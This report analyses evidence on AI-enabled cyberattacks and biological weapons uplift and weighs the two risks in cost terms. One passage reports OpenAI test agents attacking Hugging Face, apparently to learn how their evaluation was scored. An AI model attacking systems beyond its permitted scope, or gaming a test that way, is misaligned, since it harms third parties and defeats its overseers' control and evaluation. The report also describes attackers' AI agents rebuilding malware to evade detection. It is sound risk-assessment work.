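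| Attacker | Losses or access reported by Anthropic | What AI mainly changed |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, spies linked to Russia | More than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body; email from at least eight organizations | Speed: agents rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it |
| GTG-50014, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | More than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records; data on about 200 customers of another company | Speed and scale: some thefts took only hours |
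| GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking activist | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets; about 140,000 records that included political opinions | Skill and scale: one person ran the campaign and built a site for looking up political opponents |
| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | About 26 gigabytes from one company, for which the attacker sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million | Scale: attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days |

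Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The activist's campaign is the best evidence for this, because one person did what had previously taken a team. It helped that anyone could by then download some of the software for running groups of agents, which had been the hardest part of GTG-1002's operation. But none of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique, and people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious cases, a person directed every step.

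The attackers in these hacking cases used weaker versions of Claude than Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, so the losses don't show what a criminal could do with the models that performed best in AISI's tests. Anthropic can also see only how people use Claude, so its records would not include an attacker who ran a downloaded model on a private computer.

### Evidence since September 2026

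Google's threat researchers come closest to describing an attack that ran by itself. In September 2026 they described a criminal who had already broken into a company's cloud systems and then used AI agents to collect thousands of logins in under six hours. IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* reported that Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous system attack real targets.

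Two months later, Google said hackers had used AI to run a fully automated cyberattack. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attackers' system was fast but left obvious traces. The system compared programs before and after security updates to work out which flaws the updates had fixed, then attacked websites that hadn't installed them. The targets were French media, entertainment and education sites, and Google found stolen data on the attackers' server. People had still set the system up, so "fully automated" describes the steps from finding a flaw to exploiting it. Notes in Russian suggested that Russian speakers had written the files, but did not connect the attack to the Russian government.

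A few months earlier, AI agents had broken into a real company on their own, without orders from an attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Politico's reporting, distinguishes this incident from the attack on the French sites because it doesn't appear to have been a deliberate criminal attack on chosen targets. It therefore counts as loss of control rather than misuse when officials compare risks.

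Governments have also begun to report cases, which matters because they don't sell AI models. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) covers the first five AI-agent attacks that Swiss authorities have confirmed. Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure. In India, AI-assisted attackers got money as well as data. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) describes a warning from the national cybersecurity agency that these attackers were triggering unauthorized payments.

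The FBI issued an alert on November 13 about ARTEX, a free AI tool for testing network security that criminals had used since at least August. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes the bureau's view that ARTEX lets people with little technical expertise attack several targets at once. The FBI's claim about skill is stronger than the one Klein made about GTG-1002, and the FBI doesn't depend on Anthropic's records.

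The number of reports is also rising. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 attacks between January 2023 and mid-November 2026 in which attackers used AI or probably did. AI carried out at least part of the attack itself in 13 of 80 cases in 2025 and in 79 of 177 in 2026. Some of the increase may be due to investigators starting to look for AI. Only 57 of the 289 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers. The database lists 25 attacks that AI ran on its own, but Google presented its November case as the first, so the two evidently use different standards.

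### Against the worst earlier attacks

No publicly confirmed attack run mainly by AI has done as much damage as the worst attacks people have carried out without it. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2017, the WannaCry malware forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments, and NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, stopped factories and shipping terminals and cost an estimated $10 billion. The AI-run campaigns have mostly stolen data, and none has been as large as the 2013 Yahoo breach, in which hackers took information from all three billion accounts.

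The attackers' aims explain part of the gap. Spies usually want to stay hidden, and extortionists want a victim who can still pay. In the Mexican case, the attacker seems to have wanted government identities. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, wrote in a company blog post quoted by Live Science that the attacker could just as easily have used the same access to delete all the data and leave the systems beyond recovery.

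## What tests of AI help with biology have found

No AI-enabled biological attacks are known, unlike in cyber offense, where there have been thefts in Mexico and intrusions into French websites. Researchers have therefore had to check the warnings of 2023 indirectly, by quizzing AI models, asking volunteers to plan attacks on paper, and putting beginners in a laboratory for eight weeks. AI has done far better on the quizzes than at helping beginners in the laboratory, and much of the disagreement about biological risk is over how to interpret that gap.

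### The first tests

Gryphon Scientific, the biosecurity firm that Rocco Casagrande chaired, began testing models for AI developers in February 2023. According to Casagrande's *Written Statement* (2023), the firm's specialists wrote several dozen questions for Anthropic about the knowledge needed at each stage of making and using a biological weapon. They asked each question at least ten times because a model may answer differently each time. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time.

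Gryphon also tested versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, and these did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that the same study would probably have found a low risk a year earlier, and that a year later, models that could truly help with misuse might already exist.

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) came out the day after Amodei's Senate testimony. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing a version of the company's model that lacked its public monitoring and enforcement tools. Anthropic thought models could speed up misuse compared with the internet alone, and could let people do things they otherwise couldn't, but that both effects were "likely small today." Larger models did better, and Anthropic worried the danger might arrive in two to three years.

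None of this work had a comparison group. Anthropic listed a comparison with a search engine as an important next experiment, and in December Casagrande wrote that nobody had yet run a large enough one. The warning of 2023 was therefore based on real evidence about what models knew and how fast they were improving, but that evidence didn't show how much the models added to what a person could find elsewhere.

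In an early comparison by RAND, with Gryphon's help, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams plan an attack on paper for *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. The study used four scenarios and 15 three-person teams, all with internet access. In each scenario, two teams also had a chatbot, each a different one (Walsh, 2024). The plans made with chatbots were not significantly better than the others, and RAND concluded that the existing models "did not measurably change the risk." None of the plans would have worked, and all scored between "untenable" and "problematic," according to the finding quoted in a forum post, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*.

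With so few teams, one talented biologist could have affected the results more than the software did, and RAND's researchers acknowledged that the results were sensitive to who was on each team. In December 2023, Casagrande reported early results in which teams with a model had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, though not the scientific side. RAND's final conclusion included no such advantage. Walsh objected to RAND's claim that language models don't increase the risk of an attack by non-state groups, because the study had tested only planning.

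OpenAI published a larger study the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Its participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone had the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. They wrote answers to five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and experts scored the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model.

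GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI described the result as at most a mild uplift. The study was so small that only a very large effect could have been statistically significant. The biologists' larger gain may not be due to their training, because they also received a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions. The study can't separate the two effects.

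### When developers could no longer rule it out

In March 2025, Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reported another small planning study. This time, beginners with a model did somewhat better than those without one, but even the best plan from the group with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

That spring SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Its designers wanted questions that depend on hands-on experience and that virologists find hard even with the internet. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the virologists who took the test, even though they were answering questions in their own specialties.

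The virologists' scores were low, however, so a model can beat most of them and still be wrong much of the time. The test has 279 questions, of which 172 require images. On the other 107, experts were right only 21.1% of the time, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The questions also leave out explicitly hazardous material, so a high score is only indirect evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon.

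The result still mattered a great deal to the companies. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) explains that developers had been able to cite models scoring below experts as a reason to think the risk was low. They could no longer do this once models outscored the experts.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, saying it could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a weapon. In July, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological and chemical risk, without definite evidence that it could give a novice such help.

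"Cannot rule out" is an unusual standard of proof because, as under Anthropic's CBRN thresholds, a company must add safeguards if it is unsure whether a model is dangerous. The standard is reasonable when proof might not come until there is an epidemic, but it makes the companies' decisions easy to misread, since a company might have to add safeguards simply because its tests were weak. The 2025 decisions show that Anthropic and OpenAI no longer had enough evidence to be reassured, but not that either company had found the danger Amodei described.

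Opinion elsewhere was moving in the same direction. RAND, which had published the reassuring 2024 study, released *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* in 2025. In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm. Two months later, Anthropic called Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model so far, but said it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into real-world uplift.

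### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 beginners in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

The researchers randomly gave 77 participants the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. Their five tasks modeled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks made up the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each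 sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, so the trial gives no reason to think that AI made people less likely to succeed. It is also weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

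AI appeared to help more with the earlier steps. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the others, of whom 55% succeeded. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

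That interval runs from AI reducing a beginner's chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI was useless or even a slight hindrance, though the statistical model put the probability that it helped at least a little at about 85%. The results do make a fivefold or tenfold increase unlikely, and an increase of that size is closer to what people have in mind when they imagine a chatbot turning an amateur into a virologist.

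The estimate for completing the whole core sequence was similar, at 1.32 times the rate without AI, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Even at the top of that range, only about 15% of beginners would have finished with AI, compared with the 6.6% who finished without it. Whether a company "cannot rule out" a dangerous effect therefore depends on how large an effect it fears. This trial can't rule out a doubling of success, but it probably can rule out a tenfold increase.

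The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had an equipped laboratory and materials provided, and did separate tasks rather than one continuous project. But it may also have underestimated how much AI can help. Participants had only four hours of training with the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The models also dated from mid-2025, and according to METR, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

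### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them. The group consisted of biosecurity experts, virologists, and "superforecasters," people with a record of accurate predictions. Their median forecasts for completing the core sequence were:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
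|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, even though they knew the work best. They also greatly overestimated how well the group without AI would do, so they may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. This is a reason for some caution about the 2023 expert warnings, which came from people with similar backgrounds. But the virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, a smaller relative gain than the superforecasters expected, so they mainly overestimated beginners rather than AI.

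The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Evidently, most didn't base their view of the danger on whether a chatbot could help a beginner in the summer of 2025. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models.

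Those predictions could prove too low, as many forecasts of AI progress have. METR has proposed running such trials twice a year, partly because companies usually have only days or weeks between training a model and releasing it. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which isn't much for a large AI company, but it took four people more than a year of dedicated work. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relied on that trial for evidence about novices in the laboratory and described the evidence on laboratory uplift as mixed.

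### Whether AI can teach laboratory skill

Some researchers had long expected a result like this. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs at George Mason University, argues in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* that written instructions are a small part of what a weapons maker needs. State programs with money, trained scientists and detailed documents still struggled to reproduce earlier work, because much of the skill belonged to people who had worked together for years. By this reasoning, a lone attacker with a chatbot should have even more trouble.

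*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Peppin and colleagues, gives a different reason for skepticism, finding that the studies available in 2024 were early, often speculative, and limited in their methods.

Some details of Hong and colleagues' trial support the argument from tacit knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because watching someone do laboratory work teaches more than reading about it. Participants with AI also found it less helpful as the weeks went on, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

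But some of the trial's results count against that argument. The researchers had expected beginners to find growing cells difficult, because it takes sterile technique and a trained eye, but more than half of the group without AI managed it. Participants did much worse on the DNA task, partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could make fewer of these mistakes, which were in the information participants received rather than in their manual skill.

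Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher who worked on the virology test, has suggested that people may call some knowledge "tacit" only because it consists of more scattered details than anyone can remember without years of experience. A language model can recall those details, which would help it coach a beginner and could explain why o3 did so well on questions about hands-on work. His suggestion doesn't explain how a beginner would know which question to ask or notice a wrong answer.

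Automation could remove some of the need for skilled laboratory workers. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), AI agents did better than the median human expert on all three computer-based biology tasks, one of which was writing code for a laboratory robot. In three follow-up experiments, code written by an OpenAI model ran on a real robot and assembled DNA correctly. The agents were weaker at a task that required new reasoning rather than published procedures. According to Transformer, complex laboratory work still involves too many steps to automate completely. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a test, run with the startup Red Queen Bio, of how well a model can propose experiments and revise them after seeing the results.

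The gap between computer work and laboratory work is large even for beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The best estimate from the laboratory was 1.42. The two figures measure different things, so the difference between them isn't meaningful, but together they suggest that physical work remains a substantial obstacle.

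However, beginners may be the wrong people to test. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI will make experts dangerous before it makes novices dangerous. Someone with a biology degree can ask a more precise question and is more likely to catch a bad answer. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were also more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. The laboratory trial provides little evidence on this, because almost everyone in it was a beginner. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run, since experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define.

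### What developers found in 2026

Anthropic's assessments of its strongest models also came to focus more on skilled attackers. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was thus more worried about help with known kinds of weapon than with new ones. This assessment is less relevant to the untrained lone attacker who featured so often in the 2023 debate.

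SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index continued to rise, but some newer models score lower than older ones from the same company because they refuse more questions. A lower score can therefore reflect better safeguards rather than less ability.

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which described the hacking groups, also provides evidence from actual users. It covers five cases of biological research that Anthropic considered dangerous enough to stop. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes them. In one, someone asked for help with a grant application that described the researchers as civilians, although Anthropic found links to a military research institute. Anthropic's safety filter blocked the request. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The safeguards kept the researcher from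 using the more capable models, and Anthropic estimated that the weaker ones gave only limited uplift, mostly in planning studies and analyzing data.

These cases are much harder to interpret than a break-in, because the same experiment may help with a vaccine or a weapon, and Anthropic often couldn't tell which the researcher wanted. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein said of the military case, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who reviewed the report before publication, saw the report as real-world evidence for the concern that bad actors were secretly trying to use advanced AI. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

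There may be many more such cases. Báo Gia Lai's *Anthropic cảnh báo nguy cơ AI bị lợi dụng*, a Vietnamese news report, says Anthropic found about 35 pieces of worrying research in one 30-day review and considered the risk of AI being used for biological or chemical weapons low but not zero. Most of the people in the cases described in detail were working scientists with institutional backing, which fits the view that monitoring should focus on trained users. These cases show that people sought AI's help, but how much it helped can only be judged from the results.

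### Amodei's two to three years

Amodei's forecast covered roughly July 2025 to July 2026. In a post from the week of his testimony, Anthropic wrote that the risks "may be actualized" in that period if nobody reduced them. A forecast this cautious is hard to prove wrong, and a fair check has to cover what models could do by then as well as what anyone did with them.

His prediction about knowledge came true slightly early, when o3 outscored most virologists on a test in the spring of 2025. But he had warned of large-scale misuse, and a high test score doesn't show that a model can help someone carry out an attack. The laboratory trial, held at the very start of the period he had forecast, found no significant benefit for beginners on the complete task. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports Anthropic's own later view that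 Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, weren't capable enough to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biological research.

The evidence from the end of the three-year period is more favorable to Amodei's forecast. A month before the period ended, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 could give serious help with real weapons. However, this was the company's own assessment, and it applied to attackers who already had resources and to the model without its safeguards. The lack of an attack is weak evidence against the forecast, because Amodei was predicting what would happen if nobody acted to prevent it, and developers had been adding safeguards since at least May 2025.

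By July 2026, the evidence had not borne out the forecast that AI would soon make biological attacks possible for many more people. The forecast may have been only a year or two early, and the 2025 trial cannot show what a beginner could do with 2026 models. In June 2026, Amodei also treated the biological risks as still to come.

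## Whether the worst case or the likely loss should decide

Cyber attacks cause losses every day, while the main reason to worry about biological misuse is a disaster that has never happened. A government that prepares only for the worst case may neglect harm that people suffer every year, but if it looks only at past losses, it won't be ready for new threats. The usual way to compare the two risks is to multiply the likelihood of a loss by its size, but for AI misuse the result depends heavily on a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

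### Weighing a rare disaster against frequent losses

One can define the weight a risk deserves in policy as:

*weight* = *added probability* × *loss* × *preventable share*

The added probability is how much AI raises the chance of the event in a given year. The loss is the harm the event would cause, and the preventable share is the fraction of the added probability that a policy could remove. For events that happen many times a year, the expected number of extra events replaces the added probability.

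Suppose a pandemic kills one million people. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, so by that measure the pandemic would cost $10 trillion. Suppose also that a cyber attack costs $10 billion, a thousandth as much. If policy could prevent the same share of both, biology would deserve more weight if AI raised the chance of the pandemic by more than a thousandth as much as it raised the chance of the cyber attack. For example, if AI added ten percentage points to the yearly chance of the cyber attack, biology would deserve more weight if AI added more than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of the pandemic.

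The comparison changes if the cyber attack is larger or easier to prevent:

| Cost of the cyber attack | Preventable share | Biology ranks first if AI's added probability for the pandemic exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Equal | 1/1,000 of the cyber figure |
| $10 billion | Ten times higher for cyber | 1/100 of the cyber figure |
| $1 trillion | Equal | 1/10 of the cyber figure |
| $1 trillion | Ten times higher for cyber | The cyber figure itself |

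In the last row, the pandemic still causes ten times as much loss as the cyber attack, but biology ranks first only if AI increases the likelihood of the pandemic by a larger amount. Someone could therefore agree with Amodei that a pandemic would be far worse and still rank cyber first.

The formula also treats a certain loss of $1 billion as equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion. Many people would pay more to avoid the second, because a society can absorb steady losses but may not recover from a single enormous one. Putting a price on lives is also disputed, which is partly why Anterola and colleagues measured biological harm in casualties.

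### What earlier attacks and pandemics cost

The $10 billion in the example is the White House's estimate for NotPetya, the malware that the Russian military released in 2017. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites a security company's finding that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. Much of the $10 billion is guesswork. A Council on Foreign Relations review found that companies had reported about $1.2 billion in losses by the end of 2017, though the real cost was probably much higher. A later analysis by the Irregular Warfare Initiative accounted for nearly half of the $10 billion, then estimated Russia's share partly by doubling the number of known victims there. Security Boulevard's *London Calling* (2024) puts the cost of recovering from WannaCry at $4 billion to $8 billion.

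Ordinary cybercrime costs far more than either attack. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the worldwide total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate scales up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, then adds spending on security. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a summary by GovAI, the research organization that published the work, divides the total into $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in costs to businesses and $100 billion in extra spending on defense.

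Other figures for cybercrime vary enormously. The FBI received reports of only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, since many victims never report a crime. *'What a fool I was'* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) describes a similar gap for scams, with $15.9 billion reported against estimates of around $500 billion a year. At the other extreme, Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) repeats the company's prediction of $10.5 trillion for 2025. If that were right, cybercrime would cost more every year than the pandemic in the example. But the company got the number by increasing a 2015 figure of $3 trillion every year, and it included losses that are very hard to measure, such as damage to reputations. NIST, the US government's standards agency, notes that most estimates, including widely cited ones, lack technical details of how they were produced.

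Natural pandemics show how large the loss from biological misuse could be. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each killed about a million people worldwide, and that the 1918 pandemic killed at least 50 million. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 led to about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. A death toll of one million is therefore a modest assumption for a pandemic. However, nobody designed or released these diseases as weapons, so their history doesn't show how likely an attacker would be to start a pandemic.

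The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and infected 17 others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* ranks them among the worst biological attacks in history. At $10 million a life, those deaths come to $50 million, much less than the shipping company Maersk alone lost to the NotPetya cyberattack. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says that there has been no major biological or chemical terrorism incident involving AI, though he mentions a case in India in which people consulted AI models about making poisons such as ricin. Ricin does not spread from person to person, so the case is weak evidence about pandemics.

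### Putting estimates into the formula

Righetti estimates that expected deaths from biological attacks by lone attackers and very small groups would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year in his AI scenario. At $10 million a life, the extra 12,000 deaths amount to $120 billion a year. That equals the losses from twelve attacks the size of NotPetya every year, or a 24% rise in global cybercrime losses as estimated by Lukosiute and colleagues.

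Anterola and colleagues offer a comparable estimate for cyber. If anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview through an ordinary online service, they estimate the extra harm would be about $68 billion a year. Around $50 billion would come from common crimes such as phishing and simple malware, and $18 billion from more skilled attackers. They assume that defenders get no benefit from AI and describe the result as an illustration rather than a forecast.

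Although one pandemic costs a thousand times as much as one NotPetya, the two yearly totals differ by less than a factor of two. The pandemic is rare even in Righetti's scenario, while cybercrime happens all the time, and a small increase in its $500 billion yearly cost is a lot of money. The share of harm that policy can prevent could then easily determine which risk ranks higher. If policy could prevent half of the added cyber harm but only a quarter of the added biological harm, cyber would rank slightly higher.

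Neither total is reliable enough to decide the matter, though. Righetti assumed that AI would become able to help graduates make viruses, but the 2025 laboratory trial found that it helped much less than that. If AI instead multiplied his original 2,000 deaths by 1.32, the trial's best estimate for completing the core sequence, it would add 640 deaths a year, or about $6 billion. This calculation is also crude, since the trial covered only part of an attack, but it shows how much the biological figure depends on whether one uses a measured ability or a possible future one.

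The cyber figure depends just as much on judgment. Anterola and colleagues chose the number and cost of each type of attack to make the total match the $500 billion estimate, so the large share for common crimes is an assumption rather than a finding. They took some of their probabilities from Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), who built nine detailed models of how AI could add to cyber attacks. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine, a ransomware attack on a smaller business.

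An official in 2023 could have done the same multiplication with even weaker numbers. The first Trump White House estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, whereas NIST's high estimate for all US industries was $770 billion. Natural pandemics had shown how many people a disease could kill, but nobody had run a large trial of how much AI helped with biological misuse. The official could reasonably have put biology first because a small added probability of a pandemic would outweigh the loss from one large cyber attack, but comparing it with all cybercrime would have given a much less certain answer.

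### What surveyed experts expect by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey, a Delphi study in which experts answered the same questions in several rounds and could revise their answers after reading other people's anonymous reasons. The study ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, who rated only the risks they knew about.

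The study's definition of a catastrophe included more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and civilization-scale intangible harm such as a global collapse of democracy, any one of which was enough. On average, the experts gave "weapons and cyberattacks" a 21% probability (95% interval, 15% to 27.5%) of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments added no new protections, and 12% if they added practical, cost-effective ones. About 27% of the experts named the category among their three greatest concerns, more than named any other.

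However, Saeri and colleagues' results don't show whether biology or cyber ranks higher, because that one category includes malware, biological weapons and autonomous weapons such as armed drones. Another category, "dangerous capabilities," also combines hacking with weapons design, and it scored almost the same. They acknowledge that their groupings may hide important differences, and explain that finer ones would have made the survey too long.

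The definition of catastrophe also makes it easier for cyber to qualify. It treats $100 billion as equivalent to one million deaths, or $100,000 a life. At $10 million a life, $100 billion would be equivalent to 10,000 deaths. The experts were judging total harm over five years. Someone who expected AI to raise annual losses from ordinary cybercrime 4% above their current level, or by $20 billion a year, could reach $100 billion without expecting any single disaster. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already caused more damage than that every year.

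The probabilities may also be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and some had volunteered. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Estimates for 2030 in earlier forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, although one tournament defined a catastrophe as around 800 million deaths.

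Anterola and colleagues instead propose minimum levels at which every company would have to add safeguards. As a benchmark, they use California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Treating those two thresholds as equivalent values each casualty at $20 million, 200 times the value implied by the Delphi study. An official's ranking of risks would therefore depend partly on which of these definitions the official chose.

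For cyber, they propose applying the safeguards once a model can complete "The Last Ones," AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with a fixed amount of computing. They call for a confidence interval for the model's success rate whose lower end is above zero, but a single complete attack would satisfy that. They think this threshold would make sense even if their dollar estimates were wrong, since no model released before 2026 had completed the attack.

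For biology, Anterola and colleagues could not set a usable level. A suitable test would have to cover a whole attack, leave room for models to improve, and have the support of outside experts. No existing test does all three. The researchers suggest that a future rule might look, for example, for strong evidence that AI has doubled an attacker's chance of getting through the practical stages where attackers now get stuck. If governments adopted only the cyber rule in the meantime, cyber would get stricter treatment because it is easier to test. In 2023, ease of testing had instead helped put biology first at Anthropic.

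### The dispute over small probabilities

A well-known weakness of arguing from worst cases is that a large enough disaster can outweigh anything. Suppose AI is claimed to add a one-in-a-million yearly chance that an organism such as mirror life will kill all eight billion people on Earth. At $10 million a life, the expected cost is $80 billion a year, more than Anterola and colleagues' total estimate for cyber. If the chance were one in a billion, the cost would be $80 million. No experiment could tell these two probabilities apart, so the policy would depend on which one someone chose to assume.

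Defenders of the argument reply that leaving out a danger because nobody can measure it amounts to setting its probability at zero, which is a much stronger claim than one in a million and has no better evidence behind it. An official who declines to estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic still has to decide how much to spend on vaccines, and whatever amount they choose makes sense only if that chance falls within some range.

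The reply is a convincing argument against assigning a probability of zero, but it doesn't help anyone choose among the other numbers. Anterola and colleagues explain that experts can refine their estimates of each step in a biological attack, but cannot check the result against attacks that have never happened. Analysts can limit the problem by working out how likely the disaster would have to be to change the decision, then asking whether any evidence bears on a probability of that size. In the first example, that threshold was a hundredth of a percentage point a year for a pandemic that kills a million people. Laboratory trials and studies of past weapons programs can at least inform a judgment about that. They provide almost no evidence about a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, so it is reasonable to study such dangers without letting them decide the ranking.

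The same objection applies to cyber, though people raise it less often. The LessWrong post *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year* argues that if cybercrime really cost more than $1 trillion a year, a tool that made attackers just 1% more productive would do over $10 billion of harm, enough to cross a threshold that some people have suggested for banning AI models. By that reasoning, according to the post, a government might have to ban any useful improvement to software. With Lukosiute and colleagues' lower total, a 2% rise in losses would be enough to cross the threshold. Nobody could detect a rise that small, because researchers know the total only to within a factor of ten, so the likely loss from AI-assisted crime also depends on a small number that nobody has measured.

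### Whether cyber has a comparable worst case

Warnings of a catastrophic cyber attack most often focus on the power grid. Code can destroy physical equipment, as when Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, reportedly ruined about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. A long blackout would also do much of its damage beyond the grid itself. In 2015 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published a scenario in which hackers cut off power to 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington, DC. According to the blog post *UK Govt. Warns on Growing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), experts expected deaths to rise as health and safety systems failed, ports to close, and water to run short as electric pumps stopped.

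In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026), Matthew van der Merwe estimates that a $100 billion attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about ten thousand times as much disruption as any recorded cyber attack on a grid has caused. The attackers could either damage equipment that is hard to replace, or set off a spreading blackout and then keep the power from coming back.

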